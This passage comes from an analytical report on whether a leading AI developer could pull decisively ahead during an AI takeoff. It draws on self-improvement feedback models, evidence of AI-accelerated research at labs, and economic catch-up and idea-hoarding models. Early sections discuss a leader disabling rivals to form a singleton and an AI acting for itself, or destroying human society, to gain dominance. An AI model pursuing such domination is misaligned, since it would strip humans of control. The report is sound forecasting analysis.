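Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which Christiano's conclusion would fail, where progress is gradual until AI is a little short of human general intelligence, then abrupt. Rivals would own weaker systems, as Christiano predicts, but those systems might be unable to compete with the leader's. Kokotajlo accepts gradual progress and still thinks one project could gain a decisive lead.

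### What finishing first is worth

A follower that starts three months after the leader and retraces its path also finishes three months later, whether the takeoff lasts a week or ten years. Being first is decisive only if the leader uses those three months to stop the follower from finishing or to make its finishing irrelevant. Bostrom supposes that the leader disables its competitors and creates a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

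Suppose this takes the leader three months after a one-month takeoff, and the mean gap is again six months. If the leader can stop only rivals that haven't begun their own takeoffs, it needs a gap of more than four months, and its chance is 51%. If it can stop any rival that hasn't finished, it needs a gap of more than three months, and its chance is 61% however long the takeoff lasts. Takeoff speed therefore affects the leader's chance here only if a rival partway through is harder to stop than one that hasn't started, which is plausible but an extra premise.

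The leader might also be able to act before its takeoff ends. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala argues that a small edge in one crucial field could be enough if attack is easier than defence. A fast takeoff would then be one of several routes to domination. Sotala adds that an AI that destroyed human society would need more than a weapon, because it would have to run its own power supply afterwards. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

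A leader that could shut out its rivals may also choose not to, as the United States arguably did while it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom expects human organisations to hesitate because they dislike large risks and their members don't fully trust one another, and thinks an AI acting for itself would hesitate less. One dominant AI also doesn't have to mean one dominant owner since, as KatjaGrace points out, copies of the most capable system could work for many different parties.

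If nobody blocks their rivals, finishing first gives the leader only a fixed time lead. The ratio of leader to follower then rises only while the growth rate keeps increasing.

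## Whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough to widen a lead

With fixed resources, the leader's growth rate keeps rising only if more capable AI speeds up research by more than further improvements get harder to find. Economists of innovation often describe the balance between these two effects with the equation

dA/dt = c · A^e

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how much research raises capability per year, and c stands for resources such as researchers and chips. The exponent e is the feedback elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by about e%.

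Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(e − 1). With equal resources, the leader therefore grows faster than the follower in percentage terms if e is above 1, at the same rate if e equals 1, and more slowly if e is below 1. In the table, the leader starts with twice the follower's capability, and c is 1 per year for both.

| Months elapsed | Ratio if e = 0.5 | Ratio if e = 1 | Ratio if e = 1.5 |
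|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2 | 2.69 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2 | 5.83 |
| 15 | 1.57 | 2 | 20.9 |

When e is 0.5, the square root of each developer's capability rises by half a unit a year. The difference between the two square roots stays at 0.41 while both grow, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. When e is 1.5, one divided by the square root of capability falls by half a unit a year. It would reach zero, meaning infinite capability, after 17 months for the leader and 24 for the follower, so the ratio grows without bound as the leader approaches month 17. The time lead stays fixed in all three columns, and the paths are the power law, exponential and hyperbolic curves described earlier.

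The value of e depends on how we measure capability. Squaring every capability score would turn an e of 1.5 into 1.25 and an e of 0.5 into 0.75, which leaves each on the same side of 1. But taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so exponential growth in effective compute looks like a straight line on the index. Most of the estimates below therefore treat A as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.

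### When one developer has more resources

If e is below 1, resources eventually matter more than a head start. Suppose the leader has resources c₁ and the follower c₂. The ratio R stops changing once both grow at the same percentage rate, which happens when

R = (c₁/c₂)^(1/(1 − e))

Having twice the resources therefore gives a ratio of 4 if e is 0.5 and 32 if e is 0.8. The extra resources produce extra capability, which speeds up research and produces more capability, in ever smaller rounds. The exponent is the sum of these rounds, 1 + e + e² + …, which is 2 when e is 0.5 and 5 when e is 0.8. A 10% advantage in resources gives a ratio of 1.6 if e is 0.8 and 6.7 if e is 0.95. A lead can therefore become very large without an explosion. A developer that starts behind but has more resources eventually overtakes the leader.

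The full effect appears only after a lot of growth. If two developers start level and one has twice the resources, the ratio between them approaches 4 at e = 0.5 and 32 at e = 0.8. By the time the weaker one has grown a thousandfold, the ratio is 3.9 at e = 0.5, but only 16 at e = 0.8. Doubling both developers' resources would speed up everything equally, so they would reach that point in half the time with the same ratio.

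At e = 1, the ratio of a developer's capability to a rival's grows exponentially for as long as the developer has more resources. When e is above 1, a follower can still make up for a late start with enough extra resources. At e = 1.5, a follower with half the leader's capability keeps the ratio steady if it has 41% more resources than the leader, and overtakes the leader if it has more than that.

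### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If software improved faster, progress should accelerate once the software itself does the research. Some of their data comes from image recognition, where OpenAI found that running a system of the same quality took one eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012. They conclude that software probably has improved faster, which implies that progress would accelerate after full automation.

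Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turn a later set of estimates into numbers. They write the research equation as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

where E is research labour, λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly progress gets harder. While humans do the research, E doesn't depend on A, so e is 1 − β. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A, which makes e equal to 1 + λ − β. They average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. On these figures, automation would raise e from about 0 to 1.39.

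Each doubling of A would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. A leader that begins with twice the follower's capability is about six months ahead. By the time progress is ten times faster, it would have about 37 times the follower's capability, provided that the follower also fully automates its research and has the same resources.

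These estimates are uncertain. Progress accelerates only if the return to research effort, λ/β, exceeds 1, and the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below that (the ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2). A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' point elsewhere that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, the return would be unchanged, but e would be only about 1.2 and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly three years. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true return could be higher.

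### With people still doing much of the work

AI doesn't yet do all of the research, so the current value of e depends on how much it helps. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They find that it requires each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

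The threshold comes from two estimates. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which suggests that effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index therefore has to raise effective research effort by about 15%.

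To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of that time, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the threshold, which would have taken roughly a tenfold gain to reach. If β is about 1, as in the estimates for full automation, 9% a point corresponds to an e of roughly 0.6. At that value, twice the resources would eventually give a ratio of about 5.

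The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. But in one estimate the researchers list, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The researchers also have almost no data on how developers divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

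An average since early 2025 also would not show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening. Consistent with that view, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The feedback probably falls short of the threshold today, but the margin is small compared with the errors.

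### Whether progress is already accelerating

An observed speed-up alone doesn't show that e is above 1. The growth rate, c · A^(e − 1), also rises when a developer adds resources, and one good idea can raise it once without starting a feedback loop.

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up inside one developer is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Including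 models from other developers reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A simpler explanation than feedback is that each company may have had one speed-up from the same training method, at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. If so, OpenAI pulled ahead because it sped up first. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before either speed-up, so it was again improving faster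 after its own and could catch up. Its progress should now continue at a steady rate, whereas feedback would make the rate rise further.

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

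gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity in a few months. This could produce the same kink in the curve even if AI had contributed nothing. The data also leave out part of the picture, because, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes, pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

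Tests of whether AI can do the research itself are more direct, and their results are mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts have. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding more at about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. Agents that exhaust the easy improvements give their developer a one-time gain, which a rival with similar agents can soon match.

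### What could hold the feedback back

Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and AI makes it eight times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double its pace. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but the company's research may have sped up much less.

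Experiments may be a tighter limit, because they need chips that AI can't quickly produce. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small experiments, and AI might get better at this.

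Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve. Once two developers had both reached that limit, they would be level if they had equal compute, but a developer with twice the compute would have four times the capability. The lead would then depend less on the feedback than on how many chips each developer had when the feedback began.

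Data could also be a bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same is true of the largest models, AI that improves methods but not data would speed up only the smaller source of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed, but in fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive.

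Training takes time too, currently three months or more for a large run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between an improvement and the better research it makes possible. In the model, τ is the length of this delay, and ρ is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. When ρ is above 1, small advantages grow, but at a rate of at most ln(ρ)/τ, however much computing power a developer adds. With ρ = 1.5 and a six-month delay, a 10% lead would take at least ten months to become a 21% lead. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, so the delay could fall below six months.

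None of these limits seems to be binding yet. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### When a burst runs out

Every improvement process has a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast. Burtsev expects self-amplification to end as a research approach nears its limits, though a new architecture could move those limits and start another burst.

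The leader is the first to enter such a burst and the first to leave it. Suppose e starts at 1.5 for the developers in the opening table and drops to 0.5 once capability reaches 100, with no sudden jump in the pace of research.

| Event | Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Leader's burst ends | 14.6 | 100 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Ratio peaks | 18.1 | 607 | 16.5 | 37 |
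| Follower's burst ends | 21.6 | 1,544 | 100 | 15 |
| One year later | 33.6 | 7,973 | 3,600 | 2.2 |

The ratio peaks three and a half months after the leader's burst ends, when the leader and follower are growing at the same percentage rate. Two years after the follower's burst ends, the ratio is 1.6, lower than at the start, even though the leader has stayed seven months ahead. If the leader had twice the follower's resources, the ratio would instead settle at 4.

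## Catch-up by imitation in models of economic growth

So far, this report has assumed that each developer makes its own discoveries. A follower can also copy the leader's discoveries, and economists have modelled this since the 1960s to explain why some poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. In their models, capability corresponds to productivity, which is roughly how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and machinery.

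### Why being behind can help

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002; draft of a 2005 handbook chapter) credits Alexander Gerschenkron with proposing in 1962 that countries behind the frontier tend to catch up. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains this tendency by looking at what happens when countries replace old machines.

Suppose the leader and the follower each replace a ten-year-old machine with the best current model. The leader's old machine was the best available when the leader bought it, so the leader gains ten years of progress. The follower's may already have been 20 years out of date when the follower bought it, in which case the follower gains 30 years of progress. If the frontier advances by 2% a year, the leader's new machine is 22% more productive than its old one, and the follower's is 81% more productive.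 The follower's advantage shrinks as it catches up, because each replacement then skips fewer years.

Copying is also usually cheaper than inventing, though often not by much. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports data on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the original firm had practical know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

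Abramovitz adds that a backward country catches up only if it has the "social capability" to use the leader's technology. By this he means education, experience of running large organisations, financial markets that can fund them, and openness to new firms. A country's potential for rapid growth is greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He concedes that nobody quite knows what social capability is or how to measure it, which makes it easy to blame for any failure after the event. Some technologies also suit some countries better than others. Small countries may be unable to profit from a technology that requires large scale, for example, however well educated their people are.

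### The model of Nelson and Phelps

Nelson and Phelps (1966) modeled catch-up mathematically in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They first assumed that the technology in use lags the best available technology by a fixed number of years. They found this unsatisfactory because firms should adopt new techniques sooner when doing so is more profitable.

In their preferred model, the follower closes a constant share of the remaining gap in each unit of time. Write A for the leader's capability, F for the follower's and p for the catch-up rate. The follower's capability then rises by

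dF/dt = p · (A − F)

per year. Nelson and Phelps had in mind the gap between the best techniques known and those in use. Later economists, including Benhabib and Spiegel, use the productivity of the leading country as the frontier.

Dividing both sides by F gives the follower's percentage growth rate, p · (R − 1), where R is the capability ratio, A/F. Suppose the leader grows at a constant rate v. If the follower is growing more slowly than that, the ratio rises, which makes the follower grow faster. If the follower is growing faster than v, the ratio falls and the follower slows down. The ratio therefore settles where p · (R − 1) = v, which gives

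R = 1 + v/p

As before, a time lead of s corresponds to a ratio of exp(vs), so

s = ln(1 + v/p) / v

With a catch-up rate of 10% a year and a frontier that grows by 3% a year, both compounded continuously, the leader settles at 1.3 times the follower's capability and is about 8.7 years ahead. If the frontier instead grows by 30% a year, the ratio settles at 4 and the time lead at about 4.6 years. Faster frontier growth thus roughly triples the relative lead and nearly halves the time lead, with the same catch-up rate. The absolute gap also grows faster, at 30% a year instead of 3%.

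The two measures move in opposite directions because the follower's capability is a weighted average of the leader's past capability, with the most weight on recent years. The average delay is 1/p, or ten years in this example. When the frontier moves slowly, the follower is about where the leader was ten years ago. Faster growth makes the leader's recent capability so much higher than its earlier capability that recent years dominate the average, so the follower matches the leader at a more recent date.

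These are long-run values, and a takeoff might end before the model reaches them. The table follows the same example from the day frontier growth jumps from 3% to 30%.

| Years after the jump | Capability ratio | Time lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Long run | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The time lead drops steeply at first because the follower is passing through levels that the leader reached slowly, before the jump. After three years the follower reaches the level the leader had on the day of the jump. From then on it retraces the leader's fast growth, and the time lead starts to rise again. At the three-year point, the time lead has fallen by two-thirds but the leader's relative lead has almost doubled, so measuring the race only in years would be misleading.

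### If copying speeds up as well

The result depends on p staying at 10% while v rises tenfold. The ratio depends only on v/p, so it doesn't change if the catch-up rate rises in proportion to frontier growth. With v at 30% and p at 100% a year, a rate that would close about 63% of a stationary gap within a year, the ratio is still 1.3, but the time lead falls tenfold, from 8.7 years to a little over ten months. As in the earlier result, speeding up every process equally leaves the relative lead unchanged. If copying speeds up by more than discovery does, the ratio falls.

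Mansfield's figures give one reason to expect p to rise. If imitation always took 70% as long as the original innovation, anything that shortened the development of new products would shorten imitation by the same proportion. But his data compare products from one period, so they don't show whether the 70% ratio would hold under a large acceleration. He also measures imitation time until the copy goes on sale, which can include building factories and preparing production, and these may not speed up as much as research.

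A partial speed-up gives a result in between. Suppose half of the average ten-year delay shrinks tenfold and the other half doesn't shrink. The average delay is then five and a half years, a catch-up rate of about 18%. With the frontier growing at 30%, the ratio settles at about 2.7.

Nelson and Phelps thought that the catch-up rate, p, depends mainly on education. They pointed out that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until they had seen a method work for someone else. Such waiting sets a follower back more when the frontier moves quickly. Doubling the catch-up rate from 10% to 20% eventually raises the follower's capability by 13% if the frontier grows at 3%, but by 60% if it grows at 30%.

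The model also assumes that followers don't affect frontier growth. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why anyone would pay to innovate if they could wait and get the results for free. They answer that the leader will keep innovating only if imitation has some cost or innovation some advantage. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model (*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, 1995), leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy when property rights over ideas are poorly defined. If easier copying discourages the leader, a rise in p also lowers v, and the ratio falls for both reasons. Mansfield found that firms routinely launched products that others could copy for about two-thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to profit before the copies took over. So the discouragement may be mild, at least where copying still takes years.

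Barro and Sala-i-Martin also make the cost of copying depend on how much is left to copy. Copying is cheaper than innovation over some range, but it becomes more expensive as the follower approaches the leader, presumably because the easy things to copy run out. In Benhabib and Spiegel's simplified version, the cost of copying is proportional to (F/A)^σ, where σ measures how quickly it rises. If the follower spends a constant share of its income on copying, the ratio settles at

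R = (v/q)^(1/σ)

where q is how fast copying would make the follower grow if it were almost level with the leader. With σ = 1, a tenfold rise in frontier growth raises the ratio tenfold, a much larger change than the rise from 1.3 to 4 in the Nelson and Phelps example. Copying that becomes ten times cheaper would raise q tenfold and cancel the effect. The formula applies only if v is greater than q. Otherwise the follower catches up completely and has to start innovating for itself.

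### When the leader is too far ahead to copy

In the Nelson and Phelps model, a follower grows faster the further behind it is, without limit, so copying never stops working. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's capability and a catch-up rate of 10% would grow at 990% a year. That is implausible for a country, because it would have to absorb techniques that its workers can't operate and its suppliers can't support.

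Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a version in which imitation becomes harder when the leader is far ahead. They also let the follower grow through its own research, at a rate u. The follower's growth rate is then

u + p · (1 − F/A)

The term in brackets is always less than 1, so copying can add at most p, the maximum catch-up rate, to the follower's growth rate. Copying adds the most units of capability per year when the follower has half the leader's capability. Below that level, the follower can't absorb as much, and above it, there is less left to copy.

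If v is less than u + p, the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, and the ratio settles at

R = p / (p + u − v)

If the frontier grows faster than u + p, the follower falls further behind forever, however large the ratio becomes. For example, a follower that grows by 2% a year through its own research and can gain at most another 10% a year from copying can keep up with a frontier growing at 11% a year, but not with one growing at 13%.

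The table compares the long-run results of the two models for a follower that does no research of its own, with p = 10%.

| Frontier growth per year | Ratio, Nelson and Phelps | Time lead, Nelson and Phelps | Ratio, Benhabib and Spiegel | Time lead, Benhabib and Spiegel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 10.5 years |
| 3% | 1.3 | 8.7 years | 1.4 | 11.9 years |
| 9% | 1.9 | 7.1 years | 10 | 25.6 years |
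| 30% | 4 | 4.6 years | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The two models give almost the same results when the frontier moves slowly, so data from ordinary times are little help in judging which one would describe a takeoff. When the frontier grows at 9% a year, the leader-to-follower ratios in the two models differ fivefold. Faster frontier growth shortens the time lead in the Nelson and Phelps model but lengthens it in the Benhabib and Spiegel model. At 30% growth, the follower in that model eventually falls about eight months further behind every year.

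"For ever" means for as long as the frontier keeps growing that fast. Suppose the frontier grows at 30% for five years and then returns to 3%. In the Nelson and Phelps model, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.1 during the burst and falls to about 1.5 ten years after the burst ends. In the Benhabib and Spiegel model, it rises from 1.4 to 4.7 and is still about 3.1 ten years after. The follower recovers in both models, but much more slowly in the second, where distance from the frontier makes copying harder.

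Multiplying v, u and p by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged in this model too. So a follower that could keep pace before falls behind forever only if frontier discovery speeds up by more than the follower's own research and copying combined.

### Evidence that distance makes copying harder

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, assuming that both research and imitation depend on schooling. The results favoured the version in which a follower can fall behind permanently. They estimated that to gain on the United States, a country in 1960 needed its people over 25 to have an average of 1.78 years of schooling. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

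By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had become better educated and, in the model, a better-educated leader innovates faster. Followers can therefore fall below the threshold without getting worse at copying, if the leader speeds up. But from 1960 to 1995 most followers improved faster than the threshold rose, and by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

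Benhabib and Spiegel don't treat the 22 correct cases as a formal test, because the threshold comes from the same data. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, the best estimate still supported their version of the model, but it was too imprecise to rule out a version in which every country eventually keeps pace. Countries with under two years of schooling in 1960 also had other problems that could have slowed their growth. The data also include no case of a frontier growing at anything like 30% a year.

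The same idea appears in models of firms. In Piazza and Zheng's *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, innovation costs a follower more the further behind it is, because it has to pay extra to use the leader's patented knowledge. Catch-up can also fail more completely than Benhabib and Spiegel suppose. In *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012), a developing economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level of technology that doesn't depend on where the frontier is. A stagnant follower gains nothing from faster discovery elsewhere, so the leader's relative lead grows as fast as the frontier does.

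Unlike these countries, AI developers have similarly trained researchers, so a follower is more likely to understand what it copies, although it may lack the chips to use it.

### How a follower can overtake

A follower that only imitates can catch up with the leader but can't pass it. Yet the Netherlands lost technological leadership to Britain, and Britain later lost it to the United States. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, propose that the leader's success with an old technology makes it slow to adopt a new one.

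In their model, two countries can produce food or manufactured goods. Manufacturing becomes more productive with experience, which stays within the country that acquires it. The country that starts ahead therefore specialises in manufacturing, gains more experience and increases its lead. Its wages also rise above the follower's. Then a new manufacturing technology appears that is better than the old one for equally experienced users, but nobody has experience with it yet.

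Suppose workers earn 2 a day in the leader and 1 in the follower. The leader's workers make 10 units a day with the old technology, while workers in either country initially make 6 with the new one. A unit costs the leader 0.20 with the old technology and 0.33 with the new one, so it stays with the old one. The follower can make a unit with the new technology for 0.17, so it adopts the technology, gains experience and eventually produces more per worker than the leader.

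The leader's firms are acting rationally, because each would lose money by switching early and the experience it gained is assumed to benefit its domestic competitors as much as itself. A company that could keep what it learned to itself would have a stronger reason to accept early losses, so the argument applies less well to AI developers than to countries. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could also pay firms to switch.

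They list four conditions for leapfrogging. The wage gap must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced users of the old one, experience with the old technology must help little with the new one, and the new technology must have much more room for improvement. If AI researchers could apply most of what they know to a new kind of system, the third condition would fail and the leader would probably lead in the new technology too.

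Abramovitz describes a physical version of the same handicap. A country's railways, factories and power systems fit together and have many owners, so replacing one part can require expensive changes to the others. He considers it unsettled how much this contributed to Britain's decline.

A faster takeoff protects the leader from leapfrogging if the speed comes from rapid improvement within one technology. If the leader had already reached 20 units a day with the old technology when the new one arrived at 6, a unit would cost it only 0.10, and the follower at 0.17 could not compete. The follower's wages would have to be less than 30% of the leader's instead of half. In the model they don't fall that far, because relative wages depend on how people divide their spending between food and manufactured goods, not on how far ahead the leader is. A takeoff made up of frequent breakthroughs that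 make old experience useless would give followers more chances to overtake, provided that each new technology starts out good enough for them to use.

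## What hoarded and shared discoveries do to a lead

Models of imitation between countries mostly treat all the leader's knowledge as equally open to copying. AI developers have some control over what rivals can copy, because they can publish a new training method, sell a product that reveals it, or keep it in-house. Kokotajlo built a small model of this choice in 2019 and used it to argue that one project could pull away even in a "soft" takeoff, in which progress is continuous and spread among many projects. He later found a mistake in the argument.

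### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In Kokotajlo's model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. It also discovers slightly more than its nearest rival, so the gap in ideas grows. To pull away, a project only has to out-invent the runner-up, because it can use whatever the others publish. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought it would have to out-invent everyone else combined.

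He then supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A lead of between four months and three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was in that era. Leads that short are fairly common in technology, so the leader would only have to keep one throughout the takeoff.

Kokotajlo corrected this in 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded 100 ideas and its rival 10. The rival needs three years to close the gap if it gains 30 ideas a year, but a little under four months if it gains 300. To stay three years ahead when everyone discovers ten times as fast, the leader needs a hoard ten times as large. Kokotajlo had shortened the lead needed for domination to match the faster pace, but not the lead that projects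 actually have.

If every project hoards all its discoveries, the follower makes the same progress as the leader, only later, and the time lead stays fixed. Each project discovers ideas in proportion to the number it can already use, so its stock of ideas grows exponentially, and the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's stays fixed too.

Kokotajlo thinks it is more realistic that the leader discovers perhaps 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public sources. He compares the public ideas to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose the world starts with 100 published ideas and publishes another 27 a year. The leader adds 3 a year to its hoard of 100, and the rival adds 2 a year to its hoard of 10.

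| | Start | After ten years at this pace | After one year at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's ideas | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Rival's ideas | 110 | 400 | 400 |
| Absolute gap | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio | 1.82 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Time lead | 3 years | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |

The ratio falls equally far at either pace, because sharing causes the fall. A faster pace makes the fall happen sooner and shortens the time lead.

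The share of new ideas that the leader hoards matters much more, because only hoarded ideas affect the gap. If that share is x, and the follower hoards at the same rate relative to what it knows, the gap grows in proportion to the leader's total raised to the power x. With x at 10%, the gap only doubles while the leader's total rises a thousandfold. The table starts from a ratio of 2 and shows the ratio after such a rise.

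| Share of the leader's new ideas that come from its own hoard | Ratio if the follower is equally inventive | Ratio if the follower discovers nothing itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.001 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.004 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo still thinks a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. On these assumptions, the company would end up with at most 1.4 times as many ideas as its follower. His conclusion therefore requires a further assumption, such as a feedback elasticity above 1, a large payoff from a few extra ideas, or a delay before public ideas reach the follower.

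### Whether leaks would keep their old pace

In the tables, published ideas reach everyone at once and hoarded ideas never leak. In practice, secrets usually leak after a delay, and the leader makes more discoveries during that delay if research speeds up. A faster takeoff therefore does increase the relative lead if secrets take as long to leak as they did before.

In 2019, Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent during a faster takeoff, because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. AI might help spies, but it might also help people guard secrets. Stolen plans also take time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. He also didn't expect much more pressure to sell products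 early, since investors already let AI companies lose money for years. By 2021 he still thought slow leaks would help the leader, but he was unsure whether they would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

He returned to the subject in 2025, in the comments on Forethought's article about whether one country could outgrow the world. He described engineers who buy a foreign product, take it apart, work out how it was made and change their own factories to match. If the foreign country is progressing at 100 times the normal speed and the engineers still work at the normal speed, their copy is obsolete by the time they finish it. Tom Davidson, who wrote the article, replied that AI which speeds up design a hundredfold should speed up copying just as much, because copying is a kind of design that starts with extra clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration.

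They had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo meant people without comparable AI, and he agreed that copying might speed up by almost a hundredfold if the followers' AI were about as good as the leader's. Weaker AI would give a smaller speedup, so copying would slow as the lead grew. A follower close behind could copy almost as fast as the leader invents, while one far behind would work at nearer the human pace. Similarly, in Benhabib and Spiegel's model of countries, copying is harder the further a country is behind.

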